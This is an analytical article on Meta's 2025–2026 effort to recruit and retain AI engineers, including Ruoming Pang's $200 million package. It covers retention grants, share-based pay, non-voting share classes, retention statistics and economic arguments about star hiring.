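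The grants ranged from $400,000 to more than $1 million and vested over three years, though Gergely gives four years in his account of three engineers with offers from Anthropic. All the grants above $1 million went to people with offers from Anthropic or OpenAI. He confirmed grants of $400,000 and $600,000 for people with offers from smaller AI startups. Two recipients told him they had not needed to show Meta an offer letter. They had said they were resigning, and their director and human resources responded with a grant.

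A $1 million grant over three years pays about $83,000 a quarter. It is meant to retain employees in the same way as the unvested shares in Pang's package. Pang left even though his package was worth $200 million, 200 times as much.

The grants did not work well in the cases Gergely describes. Two of the three engineers with Anthropic offers refused Meta's grant. The third accepted it, then left for Anthropic a month later and forfeited the shares. Another engineer, who had been moved to data labelling, was ready to accept less money to leave for Google. Meta responded with a large grant. The engineer told Google, which raised its offer above Meta's, and the engineer left for more than Google had first offered.

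Another engineer, who worked on AI infrastructure as Pang did, had offers from Google and a startup but decided to stay at Meta after getting a supportive new manager. The engineer listed good pay and working at a scale few other companies have among Meta's advantages. But the startup's founder kept calling and added more shares to the offer, and the engineer resigned a month later. Pay mattered in the decision, but so did the fear of another layoff and the founder's assurance that the engineer would matter as a person.

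These stories come from a small group of people, and Gergely's article includes no comment from Meta. Engineers who accepted a grant and were content to stay had less reason to talk to a journalist. He interviewed Meta engineers generally, not the 2025 recruits, and he doesn't say how many worked at MSL. The resignations are good evidence of what happens when a company treats experienced staff badly and then offers them money to stay, but weaker evidence about people who joined for tens of millions of dollars and whom Meta never sent to label data.

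Some employees may only have postponed resigning. One engineer who wanted to start a company agreed to stay at Meta until the end of 2026 because managers had hinted at a large yearly share award, often called a refresher, around January. The award could exceed $1 million for this engineer.

Engineers with awards from 2022 and 2023 have another reason to watch the next round. Meta's shares traded at around $200 in March of both years, and at $540 when Gergely wrote. Suppose Meta gave an engineer $200,000 in shares in March 2023. At $200 each, that was 1,000 shares, or 250 a year for four years. At $540, a year's shares are worth $135,000 instead of the original $50,000. When the award runs out, a new one of $200,000 brings only $50,000 a year, so the engineer's yearly pay drops by $85,000. Meta would have to give unusually large awards to prevent this, and engineers told Gergely they expected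 more departures if it did not.

### Meta's response

Bosworth told employees that morale was "probably one of the worst it's ever been", according to Boing Boing, and Meta raised its budgets for snacks, travel and events. Two other concessions were more substantial. Zuckerberg told staff in internal memos, seen by Wired and summarised by People Matters, that there would be no further mass layoffs. Saba said that people who had been transferred could apply for other jobs in the company.

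The second promise addressed the complaint that had driven the engineer in Gergely's story to Google. The first is harder to believe because Meta had planned a second round of layoffs for November. The infrastructure engineer told Gergely that Zuckerberg would surely order more layoffs in 2027. Competitors also took advantage of the unrest. Nikita Bier, head of product at the social network X, publicly invited "neglected Meta employees" to apply and promised to match any snack budget.

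MSL released products despite the upheaval. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta launched the Muse agent and a new model, Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model" in the company's October results (Meta, 2026). Gergely, a severe critic of the transfers, credited the company for overtaking Google's Gemini with Muse Spark. Meta may have decided that faster progress on its models was worth losing some good engineers, although it has not said so.

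### What Meta spends on shares for its staff

In October 2025, Meta warned investors that pay would be the second-largest cause of higher costs in 2026, after infrastructure, because it would "recognize a full year of compensation" for people hired during 2025, "particularly AI talent". Local 10's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) quotes the statement and reports that the share price fell that evening. Meta repeated the ranking in January 2026 and attributed the increase to investments in technical talent.

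A company records share-based pay as an expense. It normally values the shares at their price on the day it awards them and spreads that amount over the period in which the employee earns them. If the employee leaves early, the company records no expense for the shares that never vest, so Meta did not bear the expense of any shares Pang forfeited.

| Period | Share-based pay | Same period a year earlier | Increase |
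|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $20.43 billion | $16.69 billion | 22% |
| January to March 2026 | $6.03 billion | $4.15 billion | 45% |
| April to June 2026 | $7.66 billion | $4.83 billion | 58% |

Meta's revenue grew more slowly than its share-based pay, which rose from 10% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 11.7% in the first half of 2026. Headcount at the end of June was 1% lower than a year before, so the average employee was receiving much more in shares.

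The recruits of 2025 can explain only part of the increase. If Meta was paying 50 of them an average of $50 million a year in shares, as much as Pang's whole package would have averaged over four years, that would cost $1.25 billion in six months. This is about a quarter of the $4.71 billion rise in the expense between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The true proportion is probably lower, because $50 million is a high average and part of the pay was cash.

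Retention grants cannot explain the rest. Grants of $1 million each to 1,000 engineers would cost Meta about $333 million a year, and most of the grants seem to have come too late to affect the June figures. Meta does not break down the expense by recruits, executives and other employees. Some of the increase may come from the other technical staff it hired, and some from the options it gave senior executives in March. Meta is not known to have given similar options to researchers at MSL.

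Meta also stopped the share buybacks that had offset the shares it issues to staff. It spent $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026, when it was putting its cash into data centres. The average number of shares outstanding rose by about 1% from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Existing shareholders therefore own a slightly smaller part of the company, and each voting share that Meta issues to an employee slightly reduces Zuckerberg's share of the votes.

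To avoid the loss of votes, Meta announced a new class of shares in October 2026. These Class C shares will trade publicly but carry no votes (*Schedule 14C Information Statement*, 2026). Holding companies belonging to Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had 56.1% of the votes and approved the plan by themselves. From 19 January 2027, Meta can pay employees in Class C shares instead of ordinary Class A shares. Every existing shareholder will also receive one Class C share for each share they own.

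Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that Meta also wants to use the non-voting shares for investment and acquisitions. For an engineer, a non-voting share is probably almost as good as a voting one, since both can be sold on the stock exchange. Issuing non-voting shares gives employees no new reason to stay, but it lets Meta hand out more stock without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

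### Retention rates at Meta and its competitors

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Its *State of Tech Talent Report*, published in May 2025, drew on a database of more than 650 million professionals and 80 million organisations. It ranked Anthropic first at 80%, followed by Google DeepMind at 78%, OpenAI at 67% and Meta at 64%.

Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) reports that SignalFire calculated the retention rate by taking people hired at least two years earlier and counting how many were still there at the end of their second year. Fortune (2025) describes the rate as covering employees hired over the last two years, which would be a poor measure because it would include people who have hardly had time to leave. A two-year rate of 64% is equivalent to losing 20% of the group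 each year, and a rate of 80% to losing about 11%.

Several things make the comparison less useful for judging MSL:

- SignalFire published the figures before MSL existed, and they cover people hired by about the spring of 2023.
- The Meta figure is for the whole company, including people who sell advertising or work on Instagram.
- The rate counts everyone who is gone, whether they resigned or lost their jobs. Meta laid off about a quarter of its staff in 2022 and 2023, which probably lowered its score.
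- Anthropic was founded in 2021 and had few employees who could have completed two years. In a group of 100 hires, its lead over Google DeepMind would amount to two people.

SignalFire uses its database to help the companies it invests in recruit staff, so it benefits from attention to its figures. That is a reason to want to see the underlying numbers, but it doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

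Three months later, another SignalFire report was much more favorable to Meta. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that two engineers had joined Meta over the past year for each one who left. It also noted that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was difficult to assess because the companies were small and young, which is also a problem for the May ranking. Meta ranked last of four AI developers in one report and first among large technology companies in the other because the reports compared it with different companies and used different measures.

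SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026), published in June, does not update the ranking and has no retention rates for individual labs. SignalFire left Meta's AI division out of its analysis of frontier labs because LinkedIn does not list the division separately from the rest of Meta. The report found that about 9% of engineers were leaving, compared with 13% of people in sales and design. It came out too early to capture most of the resignations that Gergely describes.

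Better data on researchers came in August from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical talent. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki gives the number of people hired for each one who left.

| Company | SignalFire: still there after two years | Equivalent loss per year | Zeki: hires per departure |
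|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 in 2025 |

The last column is the ratio of hires to departures, not a retention rate. Two companies with 1,000 researchers each might both lose 100 in a year. If one hires 300 and the other 2,200, their ratios are 3 and 22, though their researchers are equally likely to leave. Anthropic's ratio is high partly because it was growing fast.

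It is possible to correct for growth. A company that hires 22 people for each departure gains 21, so departures equal its growth divided by 21. According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. Yearly departures, as a proportion of staff at the start of the year, are then:

- Anthropic: 152% ÷ 21 = about 7%
- OpenAI: 97% ÷ 4.7 = about 21%

These estimates are rough because the growth rates and the ratios may cover different periods, but they are consistent with SignalFire's finding that OpenAI loses people considerably faster than Anthropic. The same calculation isn't possible for Meta because Nolan doesn't give its growth rate. Meta's ratio of 3 shows only that it was still hiring many more researchers than it lost in 2025, the year of its most expensive recruiting.

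Zeki relies on public information and may miss people. It also excludes managers and executives, so it probably left out Velloso and Salakhutdinov. Its figure for Meta stops before the layoffs, transfers and exits of 2026. One sign that Meta could still attract researchers after that is that 21% of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Meta, more than went to OpenAI and slightly fewer than went to Anthropic.

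### How many of the 2025 recruits remain

There is no reliable public count of the 2025 recruits still at Meta. CFO Dive, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers by August 2025. At least five people who joined that year have since left: Knight, Pang, Velloso, Yu and Tulloch. Verma and Agarwal would make seven, but Meta says they never started at TBD Lab. If no one else has left, about 90% of the recruits remain. The true share is probably lower, since an exit makes the news only if the person is well known.

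SignalFire's rate for Meta as a whole gives a rough standard of comparison. If 50 recruits who joined in July 2025 had left at that rate, about 14 would be gone by December 2026, 17 months later. At Anthropic's rate, about 7 would be gone. The recruits would be leaving faster than Meta's ordinary hires once did only if at least ten more had left without the press noticing. That is possible but not very likely, given how closely reporters have followed the division.

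Even so, the comparison favors Meta. The company-wide rate probably includes thousands of people Meta laid off, while the 2025 recruits all had large sums in unvested shares as a reason to stay. Meta might therefore reasonably expect to keep a larger share of them than of its staff overall.

Wallstreetcn reported that in July 2025 an anonymous Meta employee gave a venture capitalist known as Deedy a list of 44 people on the superintelligence team, nearly 40% of them from OpenAI. Checking their public profiles would give a better estimate of how many had moved, though people can be slow to update their profiles, as Tulloch was with his website.

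## Whether nine-figure pay makes economic sense

The argument for paying an engineer $200 million depends on four premises:

- Few people can do the work.
- Their decisions affect how well a company uses a very large computing budget.
- Money attracts them.
- They work well enough after moving, and stay long enough, to repay the cost.

Pang's contribution to Meta's models isn't public, so nobody outside Meta can test these premises on his results. But Meta's accounts show the size of the budget, and researchers have studied highly paid people in other fields.

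### The cost beside Meta's computing budget

*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* argues that a company planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres can sensibly spend a small percentage of that on salaries for the people who use them.

Assuming $50 million a year for four years, Pang's pay would be a tiny percentage of Meta's capital spending. Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 is about twice the 2025 level, according to Hong's *Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year* (2026). The $145 billion is the top of Meta's range. Meta raised the bottom to $135 billion in October, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta investiert mindestens 135 Milliarden Dollar in KI* (2026).

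$50 million ÷ $145 billion = 0.034%

Pang would therefore cover his pay by making all this equipment about 0.03% more productive. This assumes that the extra output is worth what Meta would have paid for it, that he produces a gain this large every year, and that no cheaper engineer would have achieved it.

The $145 billion base is too large because it includes buildings and chips that Meta will use for years, as well as equipment that serves advertising and recommendations. Depreciation, which spreads the cost of long-lived assets over the years they are used, is closer to the equipment's annual cost. Meta reported $12.4 billion of depreciation and amortisation for the first half of 2026, or about $24.7 billion a year. On that base, Pang would need to produce a gain of 0.2% to justify his pay.

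Even this probably exaggerates his reach, since he seems to have worked on the training systems of one lab. The last two rows of the table assume that each chip runs all year at a round price of $2 an hour.

| Computing that his work affects | Yearly cost | Gain needed to cover $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Meta plans to buy in 2026 | $145 billion | 0.03% |
| All Meta's equipment and buildings, by depreciation | $24.7 billion | 0.2% |
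| One cluster of 100,000 chips | $1.75 billion | 2.9% |
| One cluster of 10,000 chips | $175 million | 29% |

A good infrastructure team could achieve a gain of 2.9%, but a gain of 29% on a well-run cluster would be extraordinary. Apple reported that 93% of output was useful over a long run on 8,192 chips. Raising that to 96% would increase useful output by 3.2%, worth about $56 million a year on the cluster of 100,000 chips.

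The pay looks harder to justify for the whole group of recruits. Fifty people at $50 million each would cost $2.5 billion a year, about 10% of Meta's yearly depreciation. Each saving counts only once, so to cover their pay the group would have to make Meta's equipment about 10% more productive or build models that earn the money some other way.

Another problem with comparing pay to hardware spending is that it would justify similar packages for other jobs. Someone who negotiates electricity contracts or designs cooling systems may affect as many chips as Pang did, but nobody has reported a $200 million package for that work. Whether the pay makes sense depends on how much better the recruit is than the next person Meta could have hired.

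### Small differences in skill and large differences in pay

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why that difference need not be large. He assumed that buyers don't accept several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and that a performer can reach a bigger audience at little extra cost, for example through recordings. The best singer can then take most of the market while being only slightly better than the next. According to Adler's summary of Rosen's view in *Stardom and Talent* (2005), stars have more talent than others, but the differences in success are far greater than the differences in talent.

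A larger computing budget can make the same difference in skill worth more, as a larger audience does for a performer. Suppose one engineer gets 40% of the chips' peak speed out of a cluster and another gets 41%. The second engineer gets 2.5% more computing from the same hardware, which is worth $250,000 on a $10 million budget and $250 million on a $10 billion budget.

Rosen's other condition also seems to hold. Ten engineers who have each run 1,000 chips are a poor substitute for one who has run 30,000, because some failures appear only at the larger size. His theory therefore supports the first two premises. Christopher Manning asked whether Noam Shazeer was 20 times as good as other people, but under Rosen's theory he wouldn't need to be to justify his pay.

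Measured differences in performance between workers are smaller than the differences in pay. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* collects estimates from the early 1990s. In highly complex jobs, the top 1% of employees outperformed average ones by 127%. Star programmers were eight times as productive as average ones, and the top 1% of inventors were five to ten times as productive. Pang's $50 million a year was about 35 times the pay of a very well-paid Meta engineer. Productivity alone would not explain that ratio, so the defence of his pay has to depend on the size of the budget.

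Rosen's theory fits Pang less well in one respect, because an engineer sells a year's work to one employer, while a singer collects money from millions of listeners. If Pang was worth $100 million a year to Meta and $30 million to the next bidder, any salary between those figures would have left both him and Meta better off. The theory can explain why Meta was willing to pay a lot, but not whether it had to pay that much.

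Apple, which knew Pang's work best, did not try to match Meta's offer. This may mean that Meta paid too much, as auction winners often do when nobody knows the true value and the most optimistic bidder wins. But Apple was training smaller models on a smaller budget, so by Rosen's reasoning the same engineer was worth less there.

Unlike Rosen, Adler argues that stars can emerge among equally talented artists because people enjoy following and discussing the same performers as everyone else. Something similar could happen in AI hiring, where a famous employer and a widely cited paper make a person known to every recruiter. A company that bids for well-known names may overlook equally good engineers who wrote most of the code.

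The best evidence on whether Pang was hard to replace is Meta's record after he left. Meta released Muse Spark about seven weeks later and several more models by the autumn, without announcing a successor. Either he had already finished the most important work or other people could continue it, and only the first explanation fits the claim that Meta needed him in particular.

### Stars who change firms

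Even a rare engineer may do worse at a new company. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda found in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008) that stock analysts, who research companies for an investment bank's clients, did worse immediately after changing employers, and that the decline lasted at least five years.

*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) describes similar research in more detail. The researchers followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They counted an analyst as a star if the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked him or her among the top four in an industry in any of those years. The magazine bases its rankings on scores from professional investors, and fewer than 5% of analysts were ranked in 1996.

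Analysts are well suited to such a study because most lived around New York and usually kept the same specialism and clients when they changed banks. A fall in their scores is therefore more likely to come from the change of employer than from a new city or subject. The researchers interviewed people on Wall Street, and 85% of them believed that an analyst's performance didn't depend on the bank.

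The results contradicted them. In the year after a move, 46% of the analysts did poorly, and performance fell by about 20% on average. The type of move made a large difference:

| Type of move | What happened to performance |
|---|---|
| To a bank with weaker resources | The most pronounced decline |
| To a bank with similar resources | A decline for two years, then recovery |
| To a bank with better resources | No significant decline |
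| Alone | A more pronounced decline than for those who moved with colleagues |
| With members of the old team | No significant decline |

Groysberg and colleagues attribute the pattern to what stars leave behind at their old firms. One analyst who had moved from Merrill Lynch to a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour. They also cite a separate study of 2,086 mutual fund managers, which attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution. That split comes only from fund managers, although CBS News' *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* presents it as true of stars in general.

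The analysts' performance probably fell partly because they changed jobs at their peak and would have declined anyway. But analysts who moved to better-equipped banks had also just been doing well, and they did not decline significantly.

Pang's move to Meta resembles the favourable cases. He went to a company with far more computing power, and Tom Gunter, Mark Lee and Bowen Zhang followed him from Apple within weeks. He could also legally use AXLearn's open-source code at Meta, though no one has reported that he did. But he had lost a team of roughly 100 people who knew his methods, and Meta reportedly had difficulty writing a new training codebase.

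The comparison is limited because the rankings measured clients' opinions of an analyst, which depend partly on the bank's salespeople, while an engineer's results depend on software and machines. Groysberg and colleagues say they saw the same decline among software developers and researchers, but their detailed data cover only analysts, and they warn against generalising too far. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review uses American football to argue that how well performance carries over to a new employer depends on the job. Nobody has published a comparable study of AI engineers.

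Prudential Securities may be a closer precedent for Meta's campaign. In 1987 it set out to become one of Wall Street's leading investment banks within about four years, and in five months it hired 30 senior bankers and 12 star analysts. It offered the highest pay on Wall Street and did not tie that pay to performance. By 1988 it had stopped recruiting analysts, and it fired a quarter of the stars it had hired. Meta, however, reportedly tied part of its recruits' pay to performance, and it had released several competitive models within a year of starting its campaign.

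### Money, colleagues and length of stay

Very large offers clearly attract some people. But Andrew Tulloch refused a package reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion and later accepted undisclosed terms, and Pang left Apple while Apple was considering replacing his team's models.

Good colleagues are another attraction. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make 'Star' Hires Pay Off* reports that analysts with more high-quality colleagues performed better and changed jobs less often, with the greatest effect on turnover among the best performers. High achievers may accept a significant pay cut to work with other talented people. If that also holds in AI, an established lab with many respected researchers can hire for less, and Meta had to pay extra in July 2025 because its new lab was only weeks old.

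How long a recruit has to stay to repay the cost depends on how much of the pay has vested. Under the simplest assumptions about his contract, Pang's seven months cost Meta $33.75 million, or about $58 million a year, a little more than the planned annual $50 million. But Meta lost the work he would have done later. That loss is large if he spent most of his time learning how Meta's systems worked, and small if he designed a system that others could run.

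Short stays were common among the analysts too. About 36% left the bank that had hired them within three years, and another 29% left in the following two. Groysberg and colleagues call this turnover high even for Wall Street, but Meta as a whole lost 36% of its hires within two years, according to SignalFire's data.

Knowledge of frontier models may also age quickly, which would make a long stay less valuable. Suppose a recruit's knowledge is worth $100 million in the first year and half as much in each year after that. Over four years it is worth:

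$100 million + $50 million + $25 million + $12.5 million = $187.5 million

That is less than the $200 million package, even though the recruit was worth twice the yearly pay at the start. Meta would make a profit in the first year, break even in the second and lose money after that, so it would suit Meta if the recruit left after two years.

Some knowledge, such as which training recipe a competitor is using this month, goes out of date quickly, but general skill in building reliable systems should last much longer. Google engineers were already dealing with slow and broken machines when Pang worked on Zanzibar, years before anyone trained a model on 100,000 chips. An engineer also keeps learning at the new employer.

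### The effect on everyone else

A star's arrival can lower the group's performance for several years, according to Groysberg and colleagues. Coworkers who resent the newcomer's pay withhold information and refuse to cooperate. Loyal employees also notice when managers give a new star resources they would not give an equally good existing employee. The head of research at one bank said that hiring a star "resembles an organ transplant", because the healthy parts of the body can start to reject it.

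Meta had good reason to worry that Pang's pay would push up what it paid other engineers. It offered him more than $200 million in the same year that it cut most employees' yearly share awards by about 10%. If his pay led Meta to give just 1,000 other engineers an extra $50,000 a year each, that would add $50 million a year and double the annual cost of hiring him.

Competitors also had to respond. Mark Chen of OpenAI told staff in a memo that its executives were "recalibrating" pay, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. But pay was already rising before Meta's campaign accelerated the increase. OpenAI's stock pay grew more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion.

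There may also be a limit to how many stars one team can use. A study of analysts' rankings from 1996 to 2001, summarised by strategy+business, found that stars made their teams more effective up to a point, but adding more high-status people beyond that point made them less effective. This needn't conflict with the finding that analysts do better with good colleagues, since a team can have many capable people without many who expect to lead it. Meta put dozens of well-known recruits into MSL within a few months, and a lab with several former research leads has to decide whose plan to follow.

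### Keeping rivals from hiring someone, and attracting others

Meta might also have paid for benefits that depend little on an engineer's own output, such as keeping the person from a competitor. If OpenAI would have used Pang to improve a product that takes business from Meta, Meta gains something by employing him even if he does very little. This motive makes most sense when a company hires directly from a close competitor, as Meta did with its recruits from OpenAI.

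Keeping talent from rivals is a weaker explanation for Pang's pay. Apple was not competing to build the best models, so hiring him took nothing away from Meta's main rivals. Meta kept him from those rivals for only seven months, and California law gave it no way to stop him when he wanted to join OpenAI. Money spent keeping researchers from rivals also produces no progress for the industry as a whole.

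Nine-figure pay may also help attract future recruits. A very high offer shows them that a company is serious, and a respected engineer makes a new lab more attractive to former colleagues. Three of Pang's former colleagues joined Meta in July 2025. If his presence persuaded them, part of his package was in effect a recruiting cost, but they may also have come for the money.

Publicity about pay can also hurt Meta, because the next recruit learns what it is willing to spend and asks for more. Meta never announced Pang's terms, and its spokesman disputed reports about its largest offers, so it probably was not using the figures as advertising.

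### How job changes spread know-how

When an engineer moves between labs, the new employer gains what that person learned at the old one, apart from trade secrets. Suppose two labs have each learned a different lesson that cuts the cost of training by 10%. A model that used to cost $100 to train now costs each of them $90. If an engineer then moves from the first lab to the second, the second lab can use both lessons, and its cost falls to $81. The first lab still pays $90 and is now behind. If someone later moves the other way, both labs pay $81, so training is cheaper across the industry but neither lab has an advantage.

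Economists have used this mechanism to explain why Silicon Valley employees change jobs so often. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) found in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* that college-educated men in the computer industry there changed jobs more often than those in computer clusters in other states. Rates elsewhere in California's computer industry were similar, which suggests that the state's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses plays a part. But outside the computer industry, Californians did not change jobs more often than other Americans, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

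Frequent moves are useful only in some industries, according to *In Silicon Valley Job Hopping Contributes to Innovation*, an article about the study. They help where companies are so uncertain about technology that they run many expensive experiments and often fail, because people can then move quickly to whichever company has found the best answer. AI training fits that description well. However, Fallick and colleagues measured how often people changed employers but not what they taught the new one, so their evidence that moves spread know-how is indirect.

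When a researcher leaves for a competitor, the employer suffers a loss that the industry as a whole does not. A company has less reason to pay for a year of work on why a method fails if a competitor can hire the person who did it. The leading company loses the most because its researchers have the most to teach competitors. Meta was behind when it hired Pang in July 2025, so it had more to learn from new recruits than to lose from departures. By February 2026, Meta had rebuilt much of its training system, and OpenAI could benefit from what Pang had learned during that work.

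### Defenders and critics

*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* calls Meta's heavy investment in AI "bold but rational". It points out that Meta earns its money by showing advertisements beside what users post, and that AI-generated content could disrupt that business. On this view, the pay is partly insurance for Meta's advertising business, which brought in $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If paying Pang $50 million a year had prevented the loss of 0.1% of advertising sales, it would have protected more than $200 million in annual revenue. This argument doesn't show that he could prevent such a loss, but it explains why Meta would accept a low chance that he could.

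Elon Musk called Meta's offers "insane". He told recruits that xAI rewarded merit and that its shares had more room to grow, and xAI hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Musk had an interest in disparaging a competitor's offers. Still, the hires suggest that some Meta staff were open to less immediate pay, though the prospect of rising shares is also a financial incentive.

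Groysberg and colleagues conclude more broadly that companies can't gain a competitive advantage by hiring stars from outside and should develop their own. They also found that a bank's share price fell by 0.74% on average when it announced such a hire. Their conclusion is too strong for Meta's position in 2025. Developing an engineer with Pang's experience takes years and requires a large cluster to practise on, and Meta wanted to reach the frontier within about a year. Their advice better suits a company that already has a strong team.

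Critics also question the hardware budget on which the defence depends. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five technology companies could spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that fear of this spending contributed to the fall in share prices. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after its running costs and capital spending, was $784 million in the second quarter of 2026, down from $8.5 billion a year earlier. If Meta has bought more computing capacity than it can use profitably, a 3% gain in efficiency only adds to capacity it doesn't need, and the engineer who achieved it was worth much less than an estimate based on the price of the chips.
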